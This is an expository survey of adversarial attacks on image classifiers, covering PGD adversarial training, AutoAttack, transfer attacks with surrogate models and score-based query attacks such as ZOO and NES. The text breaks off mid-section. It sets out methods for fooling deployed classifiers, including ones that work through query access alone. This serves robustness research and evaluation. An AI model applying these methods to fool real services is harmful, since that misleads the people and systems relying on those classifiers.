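# Black-box attacks on classifiers and whether robustness to white-box PGD extends to them

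## What attackers know and what robustness to PGD means

An image classifier is a model, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and outputs a label. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong label, though a person would notice little or no difference. Researchers classify these attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must work from a substitute model or the classifier's outputs.

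In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers to withstand a white-box attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. They argued that attackers who know less about such classifiers should find them even harder to fool. This argument matters in practice because attackers of a deployed service usually do not have its weights.

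### A panda, and the set of allowed changes

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same.

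Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes to an input are enough. Suppose the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. The shift per pixel stays tiny, but the total grows with the number of pixels, and a photograph has many thousands. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

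To study robustness properly, one has to specify the perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to a picture x. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all changes that move no pixel value by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball, also common, limits the Euclidean length of the change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). These radii should be small enough that the true label never changes inside the ball.

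Every robustness figure applies only to one perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they let the attacker slightly exceed that radius. A full threat model specifies the perturbation set, what the attacker knows, and what access it has, though some papers use the term for the perturbation set alone.

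### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on picture x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues changed the target to the loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

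Here 𝒟 is the distribution that pictures and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ in S that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum were small for every picture, no allowed change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers use an attack to estimate it.

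The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the best an attacker can do within the ℓ∞ ball if the loss is linear around x, but it is an approximation for a deep network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

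PGD takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The picture after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns a point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball this just means clipping any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The formula as printed in the 2017 paper has x inside the gradient, where the method needs the current point xᵗ.)

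Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point inside the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks there and the starting point determines which one the run climbs. With restarts, the attacker repeats the run from new random points and keeps any run that succeeds. Using more steps and restarts lowered their MNIST classifier's accuracy on test images from 93.2% (40 steps, one start) to 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts).

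In adversarial training, the program runs PGD against the current network for each batch of pictures, replaces every picture with its attacked version while keeping the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 intensity levels each, within a limit of 8 levels out of 255. They did not use restarts during training, since each picture gets a new random start the next time it comes round. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the highest-loss picture within the limit gives a downhill direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because these networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

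The network's robustness depends heavily on the attack used in that loop. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM pictures in 2014, but Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε a network can overfit to the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces and show no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD avoided this but lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures, which for their wide CIFAR-10 architecture was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that there is still a gap. It compared the CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the leaderboard models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

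### Four kinds of access

An attacker with the full weights can compute the loss and its exact gradient at any point, as many times as the hardware allows. PGD and all other first-order attacks need this access. First-order attacks are those that use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

An attacker who knows the architecture and training data but not the weights cannot compute the target's loss or its gradient. The attacker can still train a similar network, called a surrogate, run PGD on it, and submit the resulting pictures to the target unchanged. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues tried several surrogates, including a second copy of the robust network trained independently, a copy trained only on unattacked pictures, and a network with a different architecture.

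Other attackers may know nothing about how the model was built but can submit images and read its outputs. In a score-based attack, those outputs include a score for each class, so the attacker can compute the loss on any image with one query. By comparing the scores before and after a small change to the image, the attacker can tell whether the change helped, and can make progress this way without any gradient.

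An attacker who sees only labels loses most of that feedback. A change that brings the picture much closer to being misclassified leaves the label the same, just as a useless change does. The attacker can tell only which side of the decision boundary a picture lies on, and so has to search along the boundary. These attacks are called decision-based, or "hard-label" in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024).

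The order is a little rough, because an attacker who has the training data but can't query the target has different information from one who can query it but has no data, and neither is clearly weaker. Real attackers may have some of both. Djilani and colleagues describe two attacks, BASES and TREMBA, that combine surrogate models with feedback from the target. They also note that some authors call partial knowledge "grey-box".

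In the original paper, Mądry and colleagues describe a "zero-order" attacker as one who can evaluate the classifier on chosen inputs but receives no gradients, and they give transfer attacks as an example. That description fits query attacks, but a transfer attacker uses the gradients of a different network and may never query the target before the final attempt. Below, "zero-order" refers only to query attacks.

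### What an attack can measure

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Finding one change that causes a wrong label is enough to exclude a picture, but a picture that survives an attack may still have such a change that the attack missed. The share of pictures that survive is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so for large models there is usually no exact figure to check the bound against.

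The bound depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Attack success rate differs from robust accuracy, and papers do not all define it alike. Djilani and colleagues count the share of inputs on which the attack changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. Robust accuracy also counts as failures the pictures that the model gets wrong without an attack. One version of the Mądry CIFAR-10 classifier has 87.14% accuracy on unattacked pictures and 44.04% under a strong set of attacks. It fails on 55.96% of the pictures, including the 12.86% that it got wrong before the attacks. The attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one on 43.10% of all pictures, or 49.5% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. A paper could reasonably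 report 55.96%, 43.10% or 49.5% as a measure of failure. Success rate and accuracy under the same attack add up to 100% only if the classifier makes no mistakes on unattacked pictures.

The strong set of attacks in that example is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed because so many published evaluations had used PGD with poor settings. It contains four attacks:

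- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls, and that maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss;
- the same adaptive PGD with a different loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class, for nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification;
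- Square Attack, a score-based query attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per picture.

Each attack in the sequence runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives all four. The combination can break more pictures than its best single attack because different attacks succeed on different pictures. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and if another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, RobustBench uses that figure instead.

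AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% accuracy under it. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the model, reports 78.21% under fifty steps of PGD. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to the true value.

PGD can mislead because of gradient masking as well as poor settings. Gradient masking means that adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients fail to lead to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this geometrically as a local gradient that does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples.

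In a simple case from Croce and Hein, a CIFAR-10 classifier produced scores so extreme that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any prediction. The unmodified classifier's accuracy was 79.67% under adaptive PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Masking can arise by accident, as an effect of training, or from the defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable.

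### Three claims that sound alike

"This classifier withstood PGD" means that it still classified some share of the test images correctly under PGD with a particular number of steps, step size, number of restarts, and perturbation set. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as it would be for any other attack.

A claim that a classifier withstands every first-order attack also covers attacks that nobody has run or invented. PGD runs from many starting points all reached similar loss values, which led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that something close to this claim holds for PGD-trained networks. The conjecture has held up fairly well, though not exactly, for their own CIFAR-10 classifier. Croce and Hein list its reported robust accuracy as 47.04%, and adaptive PGD with the second loss, which is also a first-order attack, lowered this to 44.28%.

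A certificate for a classifier is a proof, usually for one picture at a time, that no change in the perturbation set alters the prediction. The proof does not depend on how an attacker searches or what the attacker knows. Methods that compute such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very loose one. Occasionally it nearly meets the upper bound that attacks provide. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier that had been trained with certification in mind. Its proven robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

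People sometimes conflate these claims in phrases such as "certified against first-order attacks". The terms "security guarantee" and "guaranteed robustness" in the 2017 paper encourage this confusion. The guarantee in its min-max objective concerns the true inner maximum. PGD finds a point with high loss, which gives a lower bound on that maximum but no upper bound. A PGD-trained classifier therefore has good experimental results but no certificate, unless someone has done the extra work to certify it.

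If a classifier's prediction on an image is certified, no change within the perturbation set can alter it, regardless of what the attacker has access to. Withstanding PGD doesn't give this guarantee, so robustness measured against an attacker who has the weights may not carry over to attackers who have only the training data, the class scores or the labels.

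## How transfer attacks work

A transfer attacker makes the adversarial image using only the surrogate model, then submits it to the target. The attacker therefore can't adjust the image in response to the target's outputs.

### Getting a surrogate

The easiest surrogate to get is a published network for the same task. An attacker who can't find a suitable network has to train one, which takes labelled images.

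In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested how well transfer attacks work when the attacker has data similar to the target owner's but cannot inspect or query the target. They trained each target to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 5,900 digits, and each surrogate using 5,900 different ones. The attacks transferred, and they caused similar error rates in the targets when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of that data.

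An attacker without labels can get them by submitting pictures to the target and recording the labels it returns. The attacker then trains the surrogate on those pairs. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, credit this approach to a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. A surrogate trained this way learns to reproduce the target's outputs, including its errors, whereas one trained on the original data learns the true labels. The attacker queries the target only to train the surrogate, then crafts each adversarial picture offline. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, if the surrogate is close enough to the target, any target vulnerable to a white-box attack is also vulnerable to this one.

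Most published success rates come from tests in which the attacker has better data than a real one might. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 attack methods, nearly all tested with surrogates that shared the target's training data and class labels. Jalwana and colleagues instead trained surrogates on about two million images they collected from sources such as Flickr and Google. In one test, each surrogate learned only to separate one class from everything else. The resulting attacks lowered the accuracy of standard ImageNet networks by an average of 10.66% to 20.51%, depending on the method used to generate the perturbations. They conclude that shared data and labels make transfer attacks look stronger than they would be in practice.

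### Crafting the picture

Adversarial examples made by running PGD on the surrogate often transfer badly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and compared them on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Most tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. Their baseline, I-FGSM, is PGD without the random start. Ten steps of it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the pictures, but fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. A single FGSM step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%.

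The extra steps had overfitted the perturbation to the surrogate. The surrogate's gradient can be pictured as the sum of a part that other networks share and a part specific to the surrogate. I-FGSM exploits both. Most improvements to it average gradients, which tends to cancel the specific part and preserves the shared part.

**Momentum** averages over the steps of the attack. Where PGD moves by the sign of the latest gradient, the momentum attack (MI-FGSM) moves by the sign of a running total m:

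$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^{t}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^{t}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(m^{t+1})\big)$$

Here θₛ is the surrogate's weights, and μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing each gradient by its 1-norm (the sum of its absolute entries) puts all the steps on the same scale. A small bump in the surrogate's loss can change the direction of an ordinary PGD step, but it has less effect on a sum of gradients from several steps.

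**Random input transformations** change the picture before the gradient calculation. The attacker replaces the gradient at xᵗ with

$$\nabla_x L(\theta_s, T(x^{t}), y)$$

where T is a random transformation, or averages this over several transformations. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) resizes the picture by a random amount and pads it back to a fixed size. A pattern that fools the surrogate only at one exact position and scale then stops raising the loss, so the attack does not build on it. The Translation Invariant Method gets a similar effect more cheaply by blurring the gradient, which approximates an average over many shifted copies. Admix blends in a little of a picture from another class, and Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) cuts the picture into blocks that it shuffles and rotates.

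Some transfer attacks sample gradients at points near the current image, and some search for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high at nearby points too. A broad peak in the surrogate's loss is more likely than a narrow one to overlap with a region where the target also fails, because a narrow peak may be missing or slightly displaced in the target's loss.

**Ensembles** average over networks. With K surrogates, the attacker can climb the mean loss

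$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x, y)$$

or average the networks' class scores or probabilities before computing one loss. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one of the K terms.

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, and **large geometric vicinity (LGV)** avoids most of it. The attacker takes one trained network, continues training it with a high learning rate, and saves the weights at intervals. The high learning rate keeps the weights moving around a broad, flat region of weight space where the training loss stays low. The attack then takes its gradients from the saved networks in random order. These networks all perform well but have somewhat different gradients, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact setting of the weights. Djilani and colleagues measured a success rate for LGV of 87.39% against an undefended network and 2.17% against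 an adversarially trained one.

### How the methods compare

The table gives success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Inception-v3 is a third convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer, whose architecture is very different. BSR and DIM include momentum. MEF is the most successful of the methods that search for flat maxima.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
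|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BSR | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |

All the attacks except FGSM fool the surrogate almost every time, so white-box success says very little about which will transfer.

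The limit of 16/255 is four times the radius that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so these rates are much higher than a stricter limit would give. The benchmark also fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradient calculations. Many of the stronger methods compute several gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the extra computation.

Some newer transfer attacks succeed less often than older ones. Variance tuning, an early method that samples gradients near the current image, had an average success rate of 52.7% across 13 classifiers (the surrogate, seven other ordinary networks and five defences). Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame this on researchers unfairly comparing new attacks with weak or unrelated ones.

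The review's results also give little support to its conclusion that methods that adjust the weight given to each surrogate, or regularise the surrogates' gradients, beat plain averaging. Plain averaging over four convolutional networks scored 66.8%, while four such methods scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. LGV scored 58.8%. More Bayesian Attack, which samples many versions of a network from an estimated distribution over its weights, scored highest at 74.1%. Variety among the surrogates seems to matter more than how the attacker combines them.

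OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, had an average success rate of 91.2% and fooled ViT on 90.6% of images. The next best input-transformation method fooled ViT on 63.2%, a gap large enough that the OPS result needs independent replication.

### A first-order account of transfer

To see what a surrogate has to get right, let gₜ be the gradient of the target's loss at picture x, and gₛ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at x. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately δ·gₜ, the sum over pixels of each change times its gradient entry.

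A white-box attacker limited to the ℓ∞ ball chooses δ = ε sgn(gₜ). Every product is then positive, and the gain is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_t)\cdot g_t = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_1$$

A transfer attacker has only gₛ and chooses δ = ε sgn(gₛ), for a gain of

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_s)\cdot g_t \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_1$$

Suppose a picture has four pixels, with gₜ = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and gₛ = (0.5, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The white-box gain is ε(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0ε. The signs of gₛ are (+, −, −, +), so the transfer gain is ε(0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.8ε. The attacker moved the third pixel the wrong way and still got 80% of the white-box gain.

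In general, the transfer step achieves a fraction 1 − 2w of the white-box gain, where w is the share of ‖gₜ‖₁ on pixels where the signs disagree. In the example, w is 0.1. If the signs had disagreed only on the first pixel, w would have been 0.4 and the transfer gain 0.2ε. The surrogate therefore needs the right signs mainly on the pixels where the target's gradient is largest, and the sizes of its gradient entries don't affect the gain. A surrogate with random signs would gain nothing on average.

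Demontis and colleagues derived the same result for the ℓ2 ball, where the attacker moves along the surrogate's gradient itself. The fraction achieved is then the cosine of the angle between gₛ and gₜ, which is about 0.75 for the numbers above. They call this cosine the gradient alignment.

The calculation separates two causes of a failed transfer attack that the success rate alone doesn't distinguish. The target's gradient may be small, in which case a white-box step also gains little. Or the surrogate's and target's gradients may be badly aligned, in which case an attacker who has the target's weights may still fool it easily.

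Under this approximation, a transfer step never beats a white-box step, but the approximation covers only one small step from x. Over a whole ε-ball, the loss surface curves, and a many-step attack on the target can get stuck at a poor local maximum that an attack on a smoother surrogate would avoid.

### Why networks share weaknesses

The calculation shows that alignment matters, but not why separately trained networks have aligned gradients or which surrogates align best.

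Demontis and colleagues studied how a surrogate's smoothness affects transfer. They trained simpler and more complex versions of several kinds of model, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, and attacked every target from every surrogate. On the digits, the simpler version of each kind was the better surrogate, by a statistically significant margin. They attribute this to variance. Retraining a complex model on a fresh sample of data changes its loss surface a lot, so a peak found on one copy may not exist on another. Alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients also correlated with the success of the transfer attack relative to the white-box one. A test on Android malware detectors mostly confirmed these findings. However, the neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the results may not hold for the much larger networks that classify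 photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues instead measured how much room two networks' mistakes share. They asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε raise the loss by some amount γ. Under the linear approximation the number is about

$$k = \left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}{\gamma}\right)^{2}$$

up to the number of pixels, so a network with a large gradient fails in many independent directions at once. Between two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks had much less in common, with 15.18 directions on the surrogate and 2.24 that transferred.

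"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" found that, for most pairs of models, the distance from a test image to the decision boundary was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries in the same direction. A perturbation that goes well past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's as well, so transfer attackers usually use the whole perturbation budget rather than stopping at the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

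Some of this similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and shifted every digit along the line between them, without using a model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a more general explanation based on the data. It argues that pictures contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data learn many of the same non-robust features, so the same perturbation fools them. The paper tests this with a training set in which only non-robust features are useful for classifying ordinary test pictures. Architectures that learn more from this set should share more features with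 the original classifier and so be easier to fool by transfer, and the experiment supported this prediction.

This is compatible with the gradient account, since networks that use the same features should have similar gradients. The main objection is that non-robust features may depend on the training method as well as on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared supervised classifiers with networks trained in other ways, such as contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match different views of the same picture. Non-robust features that were useful under one kind of training were much less useful under another, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways. This objection weakens the account less for transfer between ordinary supervised classifiers, which is the usual case.

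Models don't always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic model can identify the class from the product of the two pixels, but a linear model can't. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, a small perturbation could still fool each model, but neither model's perturbation transferred to the other. A target can therefore resist transfer completely and still have no robustness against a white-box attacker.

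### What the explanations predict for a PGD-trained target

Most of this evidence comes from undefended targets. In a survey of ten theories of transfer, Djilani and colleagues note that the gradient-similarity tests included no defended targets and that the only defense in the subspace tests was FGSM training. These theories mainly offer predictions about PGD-trained targets.

According to the gradient explanation, PGD training should weaken transfer attacks by shrinking the target's gradient. The worst-case loss in the ball is approximately L + ε‖gₜ‖₁, so training that lowers this loss also reduces ‖gₜ‖₁, which limits the transfer gain. If training halved every entry of gₜ in the example above, the white-box gain would fall to 0.5ε and the transfer gain to 0.4ε. The transfer gain would fall further if the surrogate's gradient also became less aligned with the target's. But if training caused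 gradient masking, where the gradient is small at x but the loss remains high elsewhere in the ball, a perturbation from a surrogate could still succeed.

The subspace account predicts that smaller gradients leave fewer directions in which the target fails. The number of these directions is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so halving the gradient leaves a quarter as many that could overlap with the surrogate's. Adversarial training also has to move the decision boundary far enough, and older methods did not. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced an undefended target with an adversarially trained one, the average gap between its boundary and the surrogate's grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image, so a perturbation of about 2.3 was enough to cross both, and the attacker was allowed 5. Their training method predated PGD training, so this result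 shows what a defence must achieve but is not evidence against PGD-trained models.

If shared non-robust features cause transfer, then a PGD-trained network should be hard to fool from an ordinary surrogate, because its training penalises reliance on features that a small perturbation can reverse. An adversarially trained surrogate should work better against it, since it would rely on the features that the target still uses, but worse against ordinary targets. Djilani and colleagues found both effects for most of the attacks they tested. Smoothness alone would not explain this pattern, because a smoother surrogate should work better against ordinary targets too.

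All of these accounts predict that adversarial examples made on ordinary surrogates will transfer poorly to PGD-trained targets. If they transfer poorly because the target has small gradients and few directions in which a perturbation causes an error, the target is also robust to white-box attacks. But if the target merely uses different features from the surrogate, an attacker with a better surrogate may succeed.

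### Why targeted transfer is harder

The attacks so far were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

An untargeted perturbation succeeds if any of the other 999 ImageNet classes outscores the correct one on the target model, even if the surrogate predicts a different wrong class. A targeted perturbation has to make one chosen class score highest on the target model, so the two models' gradients must have similar directions both away from the correct class and towards the chosen one. If these directions are slightly misaligned, the target model may still classify the image correctly or assign it to a third class.

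Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones. BSR fooled Inception-v3 on 90.8% of pictures in the untargeted test but produced the chosen label on only 15.1%, even though the targeted attack had 300 steps instead of 10. A plain ensemble of four convolutional networks had untargeted success rates between 32.2% and 67.5% on four transformers, and targeted rates below 1% on all of them. Targeted attacks also overfit severely to the surrogate. An attack called Self-Universality produced the chosen label on every picture for the surrogate but on only 2.8% for Inception-v3.

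The more successful targeted attacks make the perturbation less dependent on one part of the picture or on one network's internal features. Everywhere Attack divides the picture into regions and pushes each one toward the target class. Its success rate averaged 41.3% over the 13 classifiers. Clean Feature Mixup, which averaged 37.7%, randomly mixes the surrogate's internal features for the attacked picture with its features for unattacked pictures. The review calls Everywhere Attack the best targeted method based on input transformations, but in the same test L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to apply at each step, averaged 56.6%. Everywhere Attack and L2T each succeeded on 0.2% of pictures against the adversarially trained classifier.

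## How query attacks work

A query attacker submits many slightly different pictures and uses the outputs to decide what to change next, whereas a transfer attacker has to finish the picture before submitting it. The success of a query attack therefore depends largely on how many queries the attacker can make, rather than on finding a surrogate that resembles the target. A service may charge for each query or limit how many it accepts per minute, and it may block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical pictures.

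### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

A score-based attacker gets the loss L(x) of a picture x from one query. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, took a white-box attack and replaced its gradient with an estimate made from pairs of queries. (The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses only the values of a function.) The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h instead, and compares the two losses:

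$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The error of this finite difference is proportional to h² when h is small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set h to 0.0001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about a fortieth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The attack as they tested it therefore needs a target that accepts unrounded pixel values.

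Each entry of the gradient takes two queries to estimate. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 299 × 299 colour image, Inception-v3's input size, has 268,203 values and takes 536,406 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would need 122,880 queries on CIFAR-10 and more than ten million on Inception-v3.

In ZOO, the attacker picks 128 pixel values at random at each step, estimates the gradient for those alone, and updates them. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version fooled an undefended network on every test image. The changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack. However, one run could take 1,000 steps, or 256,000 queries, and the attacker made up to nine runs per image to find the best balance between a small change and a wrong label.

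For Inception-v3, Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched over 32 × 32 colour perturbations and enlarged each one to full size before adding it to the picture. This reduced the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of pictures within 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take.

One image on which the attack failed showed a bagel. A later attack on the same image, with "grand piano" as the target label, started with 32 × 32 perturbations and moved up to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. At the larger sizes, it also sampled more often from regions that had already changed a lot. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual increase in size, it did not succeed.

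### Random directions

The attacker can also change every pixel value at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), an older method for optimising without gradients. The attacker draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers, and queries the target a short distance σ each way along every direction:

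$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The bracketed term is large and positive if the loss rises steeply along uᵢ, and negative if the loss falls. Each direction therefore contributes to the estimate ĝ in proportion to its slope. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of ĝ.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992, uses the same formula with directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used it as an attack to expose defences that had only hidden their gradients. They also tried NES and ZOO, and believe the choice between such methods matters little. All of these methods measure how the loss changes over a finite distance, so they can detect an overall slope that the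 exact gradient at one point would miss.

A short calculation shows how much the estimate suffers as the number of pixel values d grows. Suppose σ is small enough for the loss to be linear over that distance. Each pair of queries then gives the exact slope uᵢ·g, where g is the true gradient, and ĝ is the average of (uᵢ·g)uᵢ. The part of ĝ that lies along g has an average length of ‖g‖₂. In each perpendicular direction, ĝ has a random error of about ‖g‖₂/√q. There are d − 1 of these directions, so the total error has a length of about ‖g‖₂√(d/q). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

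$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/q}}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d}}$$

With 50 directions, which take 100 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.014 for a 299 × 299 one. A cosine of 0.13 means an angle of about 83 degrees, so even the CIFAR-10 estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

### Why such a poor estimate is enough

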